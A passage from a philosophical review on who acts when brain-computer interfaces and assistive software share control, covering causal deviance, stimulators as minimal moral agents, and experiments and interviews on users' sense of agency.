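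Even if Richter is right about moral autonomy, an advocate of distributed agency can reply that the dispute is not about moral autonomy. Rammert's scale (causality, contingency and intentionality) places selecting among options below full intention, and Richter allows that machines can select both means and ends. He also writes of "hybrid agents" and says that it may be impossible to tell from a piece of behaviour whether the person or the device initiated it. To find out, researchers would first have to establish how the device tends to behave. Richter does not consider this problem unique to implants, because people do not always know what caused their own behaviour either.

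Richter offers two standards for action, and whether the person is the only agent depends on which one we use. He says that a performance counts as an action only if the agent can take a stance towards it, and is otherwise mere behaviour. By that standard, the grasping program does not act. But he also grants animals a minimal kind of intentional action, which requires only that they be directed towards things such as food and obstacles. A program that steers a hand towards a cup looks rather similar. Richter therefore gives a good reason to think that only the woman is answerable for the reach, but a weaker one to think that only she performs it.

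Richter is more helpful on cases where something else has shaped a person's intentions. Some philosophers describe a good person who has been brainwashed into doing bad things. Richter accepts that she may not be morally responsible, but insists that she acts intentionally and has operational and strategic autonomy. "Who else would act?" he asks. He says the same of a patient whose personality changes drastically after an implant. The brainwasher also acted, by brainwashing the person, but he did not perform her later actions.

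Richter is less convincing on speech devices. He objects to the term "shared autonomy" for a system that helps a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles) select letters. In his view, the system only responds to the patient's input and doesn't choose the letters. That is true of a simple decoder, but not of the program that changed the farmer's "goat" to "coat". Richter himself says that delegation becomes a problem when a system changes goals in ways the patient cannot understand, assess, challenge or interrupt. By that standard, it matters more whether the farmer can delete the word than whether the device counts as assistive.

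### Getting the right result by luck

A BCI can also produce exactly the movement its user intended without her controlling it. The same can happen with an ordinary body, as when Davidson's climber loosens his grip because the thought of doing so unnerves him. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, constructs three cases in which such an accident happens partly or wholly inside a machine.

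He first sets aside another of Davidson's examples. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man clearly acted, since he fired the gun, and the accident came afterwards. With the climber, the accident comes between the intention and the movement, so it is doubtful whether he acted at all. Philosophers call cases like the climber's basic causal deviance.

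In Yashin's cases, a woman wants to drag a picture into a folder on her screen. She looks at the picture, and a device selects it in response to a change in her brain activity. The device is highly reliable but not perfect.

1. The device is about to miss her intention, but she blinks by accident. The blink distorts the EEG signal, and because of the distortion the device selects the picture.
2. She does not blink. The device makes an error that would have lost her command, but a second error in its computations cancels the first, and it selects the picture.
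3. The device itself is nearly flawless, but its designer has added a module that sometimes switches "select" to "delete" at random. The module tries to switch her command and fails, so the device selects the picture.

Her intention is one of the causes in each case, since the device would not have selected anything without it. She would also notice no difference between the cases. Yashin nevertheless holds that she acts only in the case of the failed switch, and that the blink and the cancelling errors are deviant.

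Most of the usual repairs to the standard view do not yield this result. The philosophers Myles Brand and John Searle require the intention to be the immediate cause, but her intention starts the process directly even when two errors cancel. Other repairs require either that small changes in the intention produce small changes in the movement, or that the intention guide the movement throughout. A device with only two commands, "select" and "delete", meets neither requirement, so these repairs would also rule out successful uses. Yashin rightly rejects this consequence, since a BCI may be a paralysed person's only way of acting on the world. Appealing to the evolved function of the process also fails, because engineers designed the process.

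Yashin prefers to ask whether the route from intention to result reliably connects the two. An accidental blink is not such a route, and neither is a pair of errors that happen to cancel. To explain why the failed switch is different, he has to say where the system through which the woman acts begins and ends. The errors that cancel are inside it, while the random module is an outside interference that failed. His verdict is easier to accept if one imagines a man raising a glass while a prankster lunges at it and misses, because the man still raised the glass. But it would be odd if the woman's action depended on whether the designer had attached the module as an accessory or built it in at the factory.

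Nobody seems to move the picture in the blink case or when the errors cancel. The woman does not control the result, and the machine has gone wrong, even when a second error cancels the first. Treating the two as a hybrid agent does not help, because the hybrid would also have reached its goal by luck. An event can match someone's intention, and be partly caused by it, without being anyone's action.

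She has still tried to move the picture, and trying may itself be an action. Steinert et al. (2018) regard every action through a BCI as non-basic, meaning that the user performs it by doing something else, such as imagining a movement. On that view, she has acted mentally and the luck comes afterwards, as it did with the pigs. Yashin thinks that practised users can do without the separate mental act, just as people raise their arms without first commanding them to move, but he admits that the evidence is only what a few users have said. On either view, she did not move the picture, even though she tried to and it moved.

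Yashin's analysis can also support distributed agency. If a software error can determine whether the woman acted, the acting system seems to include the software, and Yashin himself treats user and device as a unified system. But something can make an action possible without performing any part of it. A fault in a person's spinal cord could also determine whether she raised her arm, and her spinal cord is not a second agent. Those who think that only the person acts should still concede that whether she acted depends on the software as well as on her.

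Software that assists a reach differs from a pair of cancelling errors because its designers built it to correct the hand. When the woman's signal wobbles and the program steadies it towards the cup she is aiming at, her success is not luck. A program that relies on her habits is harder to judge. Suppose again that her usual choice of cup A outweighs decoded movements that favour cup B, but this time she wants A and the movements favour B only because the signal is noisy. The arm fetches A, so she gets what she wanted and nothing has malfunctioned. But if she had wanted B and the movements had been the same, she would still have got A unless she had kept steering long enough to overrule the program.

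She started the reach and can take credit for getting herself a drink, but she did not determine which cup she drank from. Reliability alone is therefore not enough as a test, because a machine that always fetched cup A would reliably satisfy a woman who nearly always wanted it. The result also has to depend on what she intends, which the Pittsburgh task with two blocks tested.

### Considering a move and making it

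Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, describes how a user can lose control without any malfunction. Mehta's main example is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant, who played chess on a computer during a livestream in March 2024. A player with working hands can consider moving a pawn to d3, then to d4, without moving it. On Mehta's account, Arbaugh has to imagine a move for the implant to detect it and the computer to carry it out, but considering a move also involves imagining it.

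Mehta describes a chain from an intention to an act of imagining to a movement on the screen. The device responds to any imagining that produces a strong enough signal, so it could respond while Arbaugh was still comparing d3 with d4. If it played d3, he might find that the computer had already made the move he was about to choose. Mehta calls such a move "voluntary but unintentional", because Arbaugh wanted to move a pawn on the screen but had not settled on that move. It fails two conditions that Mehta takes from Mele: the intention must accurately represent the movement, and the agent must guide its execution.

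"Voluntary" seems the wrong word. Mehta defines a voluntary action as one in which the agent controls whether, when and how it happens, and Arbaugh would not have controlled when the pawn moved. His only voluntary act was thinking about chess. It would be more accurate to say that nobody made the move, although his thinking would have caused it. Miller, in *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, raises the related possibility that a device mistakes a plan to act later for a command to act now.

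How often this would happen is an empirical question. Mehta points out that considering a movement and intending it activate overlapping regions of the brain, and that researchers have found no neural marker that distinguishes the two. But overlapping regions can still contain different patterns of activity, and a decoder that records from many electrodes might learn to tell them apart. The device could also be set to respond only to stronger signals, on the assumption that people imagine a movement more vividly when they intend to make it. Mehta replies that vividness varies greatly between people and that no evidence shows that it reliably indicates intention. Mehta suggests studying users with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, to find out what their signals look like when they intend to act.

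The chess example also makes the problem look worse than it needs to be. If Arbaugh is steering a cursor, it can drift towards d4 while he thinks without moving the pawn. He loses the chance to think first only if the device treats a single imagined move as a finished command. A separate signal to confirm the move would restore that chance. Waiting for several identical readings before acting, as some EEG systems do, would partly restore it.

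An advocate of distributed agency would see the need for such safeguards as support for that view. In an ordinary chess game, the player decides when to stop considering a move and make it, whereas here a threshold in the software can determine which thought takes effect. Mehta likewise attributes even a successful move to the user's imagining together with the movement that the BCI produces. But the threshold does not deliberate for the user when it ends his deliberation. If it triggers a move too early, he has lost control without the software having made a decision in his place.

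### Stimulators as minimal moral agents

A device seems more like an agent when it adjusts itself and changes how its user feels. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask whether a device of this kind that works entirely inside the skull could violate its user's rights over her own mind. They argue that only a moral agent can violate a right. Lightning that causes an epileptic seizure, for example, may interfere with someone's mind without wronging her.

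Many philosophers think that moral agency requires consciousness or the ability to reason about morality. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a lower standard. They count any autonomous, interactive and adaptive system as an agent, and as a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences, even if it has no mental states. They use "autonomous" as engineers do, to mean that no other agent is controlling the system. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that the matter is unsettled. They assume, without claiming to prove, that closed-loop devices can be "minimal" moral agents in roughly this sense, but they do not think this makes the devices responsible for anything.

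In their example, a woman with depression agrees to a device that adapts its stimulation to her brain activity. Her doctors expect it to act on circuits that involve serotonin, as her antidepressants did. After several months, the algorithm starts stimulating reward circuits that use dopamine. The depressive episode ends, but she becomes euphoric and impulsive. Tesink and colleagues doubt that her original consent covers this change. They compare the case to that of a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and performs a second procedure while the patient is unconscious.

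Whether the device has violated her rights then depends on how many agents there are:

- If she and the device are two agents, the device can violate her rights as another person could.
- If the device has become part of her agency, it cannot, because people hold these rights against others. The euphoria would be no more of a violation than a memory that comes to mind unbidden.
- If they form a hybrid that sometimes acts as one and sometimes as two, the answer depends on which it was doing at the time.

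Tesink and colleagues find it hard to say what such a hybrid would be. People who act together normally share an intention, and each knows what the other intends. The patient cannot know what the device is about to do, because its computations are hidden from her. This is a serious problem for any account of hybrid agency based on a comparison with teamwork.

It is also strange that a device should become less able to wrong a patient the more fully it becomes part of her mind. Tesink and colleagues warn that relying on rights alone could leave people with too little protection. One can avoid this result by looking for the wrong in what people did. Tesink and colleagues reply that designers lose control of an algorithm as it learns and that the doctor does not decide on each pulse. But an owner who lets a fierce dog off its lead does not decide whom it bites, and the victim can still complain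 about the owner without treating the dog as a moral agent. Likewise, the designers could have restricted which circuits the algorithm could stimulate.

A spam filter could meet the low standard for moral agency, since it works without anyone directing it, responds and adapts to messages, and can harm someone by hiding a job offer. If that makes it a minimal moral agent, a stimulator may be one too, but meeting that standard is little evidence that either can form a plan and carry it out. Some writers think it useful to treat such systems as agents because nobody's intentions explain what they do. That may well be useful, but it is also useful to say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, and a description can be useful without being literally true.

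Tesink and colleagues also imagine a device that stimulates a woman's brain so that she forms an intention to wave at an acquaintance, and the intention then moves her arm in the usual way. They say the device exercises its agency by stimulating her, and she exercises hers by waving. Even on this account, only the woman waves. It is harder to say whether the intention is hers. If it is not, the wave may not be an action at all under the standard view, because the wrong mental state caused it.

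### Helpers and supervisors

Goering, Brown and Klein (2021), in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, draw on disability theory to offer a middle position. They argue that people often need others to understand their intentions and to help them act on them, and that disability makes this easier to see. They therefore reject the idea that an agent forms an intention alone and carries it out without help, and on the same basis they compare neural devices with caregivers and relatives.

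Suppose a man whose speech is hard to follow goes to a restaurant with an assistant. He asks for the soup, the waiter doesn't understand, and the assistant repeats the order. The man has ordered the soup, although he could not have done so alone. If the assistant thinks the soup is too salty and orders him the fish, she has ordered it, even if she meant well and he eats it happily. The farmer's speech device likewise supports his agency when it makes "goat" intelligible, but not when it outputs "coat" instead.

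Goering and colleagues call this co-agency. The human assistant is a second agent, but a decoder is not, because it has no plans of its own. An advocate of distributed agency can therefore take the word literally for the assistant but not for the decoder. Relational agency implies that a person's ability to act may depend on others, and one can accept this and still deny that everything she depends on is an agent.

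Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who has written about self-driving cars and military robots, gives machines a larger role. He is willing to attribute a kind of agency to them, but denies that they exercise it independently. He thinks we should see them as taking part in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage. On this view, a machine is like a trainee surgeon closing a wound under a consultant's supervision. The trainee acts, but the consultant is in charge and can step in.

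Nyholm's view accounts for a difference that the tool comparison misses. A person supervises a machine that regulates its own movements in a way that she does not supervise a hammer. Whether she can actually supervise the machine matters more than whether it is a junior agent or an elaborate tool. The woman at the table can supervise her arm if she can see which cup it is heading for and still turn it away. With the earlier design by Katyal and colleagues, she could start an automatic grasp but not supervise it, because that design did not let the user abort it.

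The supervisor need not be the user, either. A doctor may set the limits within which a stimulator adjusts itself, and be absent when it does so. Richter discusses an implant that predicts epileptic seizures. If it only warns the patient, she can take medicine or get down from a ladder, but she also becomes responsible for responding to each warning. If it acts by itself, she is spared that work but loses some control. He thinks it should intervene automatically when there is no time to decide, and that she should be able to override it when she has enough information to make a good decision. A seizure may leave her unable to decide anything, so she may supervise the device only by agreeing beforehand to what it does and choosing whether to leave it switched on.

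## Experiments on the feeling of being in control

Someone who supervises a robotic arm, and has to stop it when it goes wrong, needs some idea of whether she is steering it. She will mostly judge this by how it feels. Experiments on this feeling, called the sense of agency, have found that people can feel in control of movements somebody else is making and can lose that feeling over movements their own efforts produced.

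### Ratings and judgements of time

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants about it. After each attempt at a task, they rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." But people may report what they believe rather than what they felt. A participant who knows that a computer did most of the task may give a low rating for that reason alone.

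Many researchers use intentional binding as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. People tend to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the time between an involuntary movement and the same effect. For example, if a woman presses a key and hears a tone half a second later, she might put the gap at 0.4 seconds, but if a machine pushes her finger down, she might put it at 0.5. She has little reason to give the answer the researchers hope for, because nobody has asked her about control.

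Psychologists disagree about what the shortened interval measures. In their review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) report that changing people's beliefs about what caused an event can by itself change the binding. The woman may therefore judge the gap to be short because she thinks the key caused the tone, whether or not she has any special feeling of acting. Binding and ratings can also disagree. Nezu and colleagues explain this with a two-stage account, in which people first have an immediate feeling of agency and then make a considered judgement that takes in beliefs and context. On this account, binding is closer to the feeling and ratings are closer to the judgement. This may be right, but it makes both measures hard to discredit, because any agreement between them seems to confirm both, while any disagreement can be explained by saying they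 measure different things.

Two theories of where the feeling of being in control comes from matter for shared control. In the comparator model, the brain predicts how a movement will look and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. The worse the match, the weaker the sense of agency. Daniel Wegner proposed instead that people infer their agency, feeling that they did something if they thought of it beforehand, the thought fits what happened, and nothing else seems to have caused it. Under both theories, a person can feel that she made a movement without being its real cause.

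### Losing the feeling as automation rises

The best-known experiment on automation used a flight simulator. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people with no particular flying skill, who had to change course when another aircraft appeared in their path. In the least automated condition, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. In the second condition, the autopilot chose the heading, and in the third it also set it. In the fourth, the autopilot did all three steps and the participant only watched.

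A message then told participants whether they had avoided the other aircraft. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and they estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. The correlation between the two within each participant averaged −0.84, which is strong, though each correlation was calculated from only four pairs of numbers.

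The binding result has some weaknesses. Automation did not significantly change the estimates at the shortest delay. In the fully automated condition nobody pressed a button, so participants judged the time from a light and a sound, and there was no action for the message to bind to. The first three conditions are better evidence because all ended in the same button press. But people who have just picked a heading and turned a wheel have also been busier, which might affect how they judge time. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, take the result to show that automation also weakens people's perception of a causal link between the action and its effect. If so, the experiment does little to show whether binding measures agency or beliefs about causes.

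Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied the feeling of control over a robotic arm in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide an arm with seven joints towards a can of tomato paste. The researchers set the machine's weight α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants which. Participants then rated four statements, including one that the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will". All four ratings fell as α rose. Most of the fall came between 0.25 and 0.75, and the ratings did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1.

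People felt much less in control even though, with α at 1, the arm still moved only while they were using the joystick, and the joystick set its speed. The machine controlled only the direction, and it steered the arm toward the can they were trying to reach.

Collier and colleagues suggest that the feeling of being in control depends on the angle between the direction a person commands and the direction the arm moves. In the study, larger angles tended to go with lower ratings of that feeling. The angle would be 22 degrees in the earlier example of the blending rule. An engineer could monitor the angle during a reach, but it wouldn't reflect any part of the feeling that comes from beliefs about the machine.

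Ratings were also higher on trials in which the hand took a longer path (*r* = 0.52). A low α could produce this whole correlation, because it gives people more control and also leaves them to make their own detours. The apparent trade-off between efficiency and the sense of agency therefore doesn't show that clumsy movements make people feel in control.

When participants could set α themselves with a dial, they left it at or near 0.5 in about 54 per cent of 192 trials. The dial started at 0.5, so this may reflect inertia more than preference. They chose a value around 1 in 20 per cent of trials and 0 in only 5 per cent. Some participants apparently thought an easier reach was worth some loss of control.

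### When assistance helps the feeling

Automation does not always weaken the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which more automation strengthened it, including Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, which examined continuous action rather than single commands. In another, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found that people took credit for an improvement that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, a follow-up to the flight simulator study, found that operators' feeling of control also depends on how reliable the system is.

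*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar effect with BCIs. Participants controlled a working BCI while the experimenters altered what they saw. Their sense of agency generally fell when the visible movement differed from the decoded signal, but the paper reports an exception for differences that corrected a poorly controlled movement. For the woman with the cup, an assisted movement may likewise match what she was trying to do better than her own noisy signal did.

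BCIs can also weaken the feeling of being in control for reasons unrelated to the software's share of control. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) point out in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* that users get no bodily feedback from the movement, have less control over the device than over their own limbs, and get mentally tired.

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, compared three ways of dividing work between people and robots in a simulated kitchen. Thirty healthy adults worked in 15 pairs, with each person directing one robot. Each pair had ten minutes to get the right food and drink to both partners. With assisted teleoperation, participants steered the robots and selected objects by gaze, then chose what to do with the objects by imagining movements, which an EEG cap detected.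 With shared autonomy, they only had to look at a place for the robot to drive there. With full automation, they chose a meal and a drink through the EEG cap, and the robots did the rest.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time when completed | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |

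The success rates of 80 per cent under shared autonomy and 66.7 per cent under full automation are weak evidence that people and machines do better together than machines alone, because the difference is two tasks out of 15 and is not statistically significant. The interfaces also differed in more than their level of automation. Under full automation, the choice of food and drink depended entirely on the EEG decoder, which was right only 59 per cent of the time in tests with two options, where chance was 50. Under shared autonomy, participants picked the object by gaze, so a decoding error could do less damage. No fully automated task ran out of time, so all five failures must have come from delivering the wrong item.

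The evidence on agency is even weaker. Autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on the positive half of the agency questionnaire (*p* = 0.046), and no two conditions differed significantly. The closest comparison was between shared autonomy and full automation, with shared autonomy scoring higher (*p* = 0.065). The negative half, which measures feelings of helplessness, showed no effect. Participants generally preferred full automation. Douglas and colleagues suggest that people with severe paralysis may care more about keeping control. This is plausible, but it can't be established by studying healthy adults.

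### Feeling control over someone else's movements

People can also feel in control when they are not. In an experiment by Nielsen, participants repeatedly drew a straight line towards a point. After a few repetitions, the experimenter secretly inserted a mirror that showed them another person's hand, and they took it for their own. In a later experiment by Wegner and colleagues, participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone behind them moved their arms where the participants' own arms would have been. Participants who heard the instructions for the movements in advance felt some control over the arms, although they had kept still.

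Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tried this with a shared computer mouse. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes how a participant and a partner who was secretly working with the experimenters moved a cursor over pictures of objects. *Conscious intention* adds that on some trials the partner alone decided which object the cursor stopped on, and the participant heard its name over headphones just beforehand. Hearing the name made participants more inclined to feel that the stop was theirs. But when participants could stop the cursor freely, they rated their stops only 56 on average, on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). They seem to have been unsure even about their own stops, and an illusion is easier to create in people who are already guessing.

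A more precise test comes from virtual co-embodiment, in which two people share one virtual body. Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, paired 24 men, put headsets on them and let each pair control the same virtual right arm. The arm's position was a weighted average of their two hand positions, with weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent that added up to 100. In one task, each man chose for himself which of four spheres to touch. In another, a halo showed both of them the same target. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control. The straight lines that the researchers fitted to the answers give these values:

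| Participant's share of control | Rating with free choice | Rating with a shared target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The ratings follow the real share of control closely, so the men could judge fairly well how much they were doing. But a shared target also raised the ratings whenever the other man had some control. A man with no control who had the same target as his partner felt about as much in control as he would have with 24 per cent of the control under free choice. He felt more involved than he was, but his rating of 2.9 is below the middle of the scale, so he did not think he was running the arm.

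This is probably because two people reaching for the same sphere make similar movements. When the target was shared, the virtual hand stayed closer to each man's own hand, and in every task the ratings fell as that distance grew. In a third task, both men also had a path to follow. When they had no control over the virtual hand, they felt less in control in this task than with the shared target alone, perhaps because an exact path makes it easier to notice that the virtual hand isn't following one's own.

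*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents, describes an experiment in which people felt more agency the more options they had. This result only seems to conflict with the effect of free choice. More options probably strengthen the feeling of agency when the person who chooses also controls the result, but they give two people who share an arm more chances to want different things.

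*ShareYourReality* (Puttur Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues, 2024), in which 20 pairs shared a virtual hand, also found a stronger sense of agency with a shared target than with free choice. But all the pairs did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the difference. The researchers also made the controllers vibrate whenever the two users' hands overlapped, to help them coordinate, but under free choice the vibration lowered the sense of agency. It may have reminded users that someone else was there, which on Wegner's theory would weaken their sense of agency.

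A fake BCI can produce a similar illusion. In *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (2016), 36 people wore EEG caps and saw a virtual third hand on the table between their own hands. They had some feeling of owning and controlling the virtual hand, but only eight of them also did the control conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

People can also have the opposite illusion and feel influenced from outside when they are not. In *Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations* (2025), patients with psychotic disorders and healthy people imagined things on instruction while researchers appeared to influence their imagination, for instance with a very weak current through the scalp. Both groups felt influenced, though participants could not tell better than chance when an attempt to influence them was real. What the researchers told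 them mattered more than the equipment. A paralysed user who hears that her new software is "very active" might likewise start to feel that the arm moves independently of her intentions, even if nobody has changed a setting.

### A hand that did the opposite

Nearly all these participants could move their own hands, but Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man who could not in *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022). He was 27 and had injured his spinal cord in the neck eight years earlier. A grid of 96 electrodes in his motor cortex recorded his attempts to open or close his hand or to bend or straighten his thumb. A decoder identified the attempted movement with over 90 per cent accuracy, and a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm muscles to produce it. The system took over a second to respond, but he was used to it.

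The researchers then made the sleeve produce the opposite of the decoded movement in some trials, so that his hand opened when he tried to close it. A screen hid his hand and showed a virtual one, which could also do the opposite of the decoded movement. He could still feel roughly what his real hand was doing. After each of 640 trials, divided equally among the four combinations of real and virtual movement, he said whether he had generated the movement.

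He nearly always said yes when both hands did what he had attempted and no when both did the opposite. In both cases, his own attempt had set off the movement through the same electrodes and decoder, so his answers depended on whether the movement matched the attempt. Serino and colleagues also found that activity in his motor cortex after the movement reflected this match and varied with his answers.

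A defender of the standard view can agree with him about these trials. If he tries to close his hand and the attempt causes it to open, opening it was not his action, though he caused it. The mixed trials are harder for that view to explain. When only one of the two hands, real or virtual, moved as he intended, he sometimes said yes and sometimes no, and which hand it was explained almost none of the variation in his answers.

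In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) went back to these mixed trials and examined his brain activity before the hand moved. They found that a rhythm of about eight cycles per second in the motor cortex was equally strong before both answers, but tended to be at one point in its cycle before a yes and at a different point before a no. This difference was greatest about a quarter of a second before the movement, when he had not yet seen or felt anything to compare with his attempt.

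A measure based on time showed the same pattern. The man watched a clock hand and reported where it had been when his own hand moved. His reports were about 498 milliseconds too early for movements he had started himself, and 384 milliseconds too early for movements that the sleeve made at random while he rested. The point in the cycle associated with a yes in the first experiment was also associated with earlier reports of the movements he had started. It made no difference to his reports of the random movements, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

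One man's brain may be unusual, so Bertoni and colleagues repeated the first experiment in a simpler form with 30 healthy people. Participants wore EEG caps and imagined squeezing their right hand to make a virtual hand close. In two-thirds of the trials, the BCI was a sham, without their knowledge. They rated their agency from 1 to 9, and the ratings again varied with the timing of a similar rhythm before the movement, most clearly in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. The same timing was also associated with stronger connections between this area and other parts of the brain after the movement began.

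These results are correlations. The rhythm may help the brain compare its predictions with what happens, as Bertoni and colleagues propose, or it may accompany something else that does. Either way, the man's answer could vary with the state of his brain just beforehand, even when the equipment treated his attempts the same way. Only a very odd theory of authorship would let the answer to "who moved the hand?" vary like this.

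### What follows about the agent

In two of these experiments, the feeling of being in control changed while the person's causal contribution stayed the same, so that contribution cannot explain the change. The paralysed man's attempts triggered the movement whether or not it was the one he intended, and he disowned it when it was not. The men with no control over the virtual arm felt more in control when it was heading for their own target. In both experiments, the feeling varied with how well what happened matched what the person was trying to do.

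A person's causal share does seem to matter. In the virtual body, going from none of the control to all of it raised the ratings far more than a shared target did, though part of the reason must be that more control also improves the match. An outcome that matches the person's goal is not enough. The autopilot was steering to avoid the same collision as the participants, and the robotic arm was heading for the same can, yet people felt less in control when the machine set the heading or bent the path. The feeling seems to depend on the match at each stage, from the movement to the goal, and on having made the choices oneself.

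The ratings in the virtual body experiment measure something real about each man's experience, but not a quantity that he and his partner divide. If they measured shares of agency, with 1 as none and 7 as all of it, a man with no control and a shared target would have 32 per cent of the agency and his partner with full control would have 96 per cent, for a total of 128 per cent. Falling ratings therefore do not show that agency has passed from the person to the machine, as an advocate of distributed agency might argue.

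Those who think that only the person acts cannot rely on the feeling of control either. A user who says that the arm feels like part of her, as Glannon's extended embodiment describes, may be reporting only that it goes where she expects. Glannon holds that people can be in control without being aware of it, so his account does not rest on feeling alone. The problem is more serious for Essmann and Mueller, who count it as a good sign when a user acts through a device and notices no interference. She may notice none because the machine is doing what she would have done.

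Good assistance is supposed to work this way, so the feeling of being in control becomes less reliable as the software improves. If a program has learned which cup the woman prefers, she may feel every morning that she chose it, even if the program would have fetched it anyway.

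## What users report about movement and speech devices

Ratings and clock judgements cover only a few seconds of use, so researchers have to ask users how a device affects them over months. Several groups have done this in long interviews. Many users describe themselves as the agent, and some describe the device as part of themselves. Speech devices complicate these reports, because the software may supply some of what the user says.

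### An implant that only gave warnings

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people who had received an experimental implant for epilepsy that drugs did not control. They held five semi-structured interviews in person and one by email. The implant recorded brain activity through electrodes on the brain's surface, and a program trained on each patient's patterns estimated when a seizure was likely. A handheld unit then warned the patient by light or sound, and the patient decided whether to take medicine or go somewhere safe. Richter's example of a seizure-predicting implant works the same way when it only warns.

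Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. One man could "push on" with activities such as cricket, though he didn't think the implant had changed him as a person. For a woman the researchers call Patient 6, the device was "like an alien at first", but she came to compare it to a teddy bear, and eventually "it became me". She could bake and shower without worrying about a seizure, and she felt nothing could stop her.

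Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy by pretending she didn't have it. The handheld unit made this impossible, because it was "always beeping and always red". She had felt strange only during seizures, but now felt strange all the time. She said she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed, as she had been before the trial. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as usual.

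The implant did not act for any of these people. When Patient 6 baked a cake, the device provided only information about her seizure risk, yet she described it as part of herself in stronger terms than many people would use for a robotic arm. A person can therefore come to see a device as part of who she is without sharing control of any movement with it. Patient 3's loss of control also cannot have come from a machine overruling her, since she still made every decision. She seems to have lost the ability to get through a day without thinking about her illness.

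Gilbert and colleagues regard Patient 6's feeling that she could do anything as a distorted view of her capacities. But they acknowledge that a first-person account is not proof of its own accuracy, so it is unclear from the interview whether her view was distorted or she could simply do more than before. They suggest that doctors might be justified in refusing such implants to people whose illness has already caused problems with their self-image. Refusing them would have protected Patient 3, but it might also have excluded Patient 6, who said that epilepsy had caused her depression and anguish and who apparently gained the most from the device.

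### People who operate a device

In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people aged 24 to 77 with various physical impairments. One had never managed to operate a BCI. Of the other eight, four selected items on a screen by paying attention to them, two imagined movements while wearing an EEG cap, and two controlled a robotic arm through implanted electrodes.

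All eight users felt that they were the agent. Kögel and colleagues found that this feeling went with the device usually doing what the users wanted and with their view of technology as a tool that does nothing without a person. Walter, who had used a BCI for email and painting, estimated that it carried out his command about 95 per cent of the time. The other five per cent of the time it carried out a different command, he said, "but still, it was me who was active". Wolfgang felt responsible for mistakes because a computer doesn't make them on purpose, although on one bad day he blamed the errors on a noisy building site outside. Karl accepted responsibility for what he did voluntarily but "not quite" for errors in the system.

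These reports appear to support the view that only the person acts, but they may not be independent evidence for it. A user who believes that computers are tools is likely to call himself the agent almost whatever the computer does, so his testimony may just repeat the instrumental view. Walter's remark is also ambiguous. He was certainly active when the wrong command went through, but that doesn't show that he gave it.

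Nicole, one of the two users with implants, said that on about the second day of training the robotic arm "became my arm". She stopped saying that she had moved the robotic arm and began saying that she had moved her own. *Consent in flux* takes her account, and users' tendency to blame themselves for the device's errors, as evidence that users incorporate the device. Nicole's words support this, but the self-blame is weaker evidence, because people also blame themselves for mistakes with ordinary tools that they don't feel are part of them. Wolfgang blamed himself because he thought the computer had no intentions, which is a reason to see it as a tool.

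In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven people who tried an EEG headset reported only partial or low control. One attributed the key presses to "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence or whatever you call it". For three, the feeling of control depended on the feedback they received. Their reports may differ from those of Kögel and colleagues' participants because of how well the devices worked for each group, since users have less reason to call a result theirs when they cannot reliably produce it.

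### How much evidence there is

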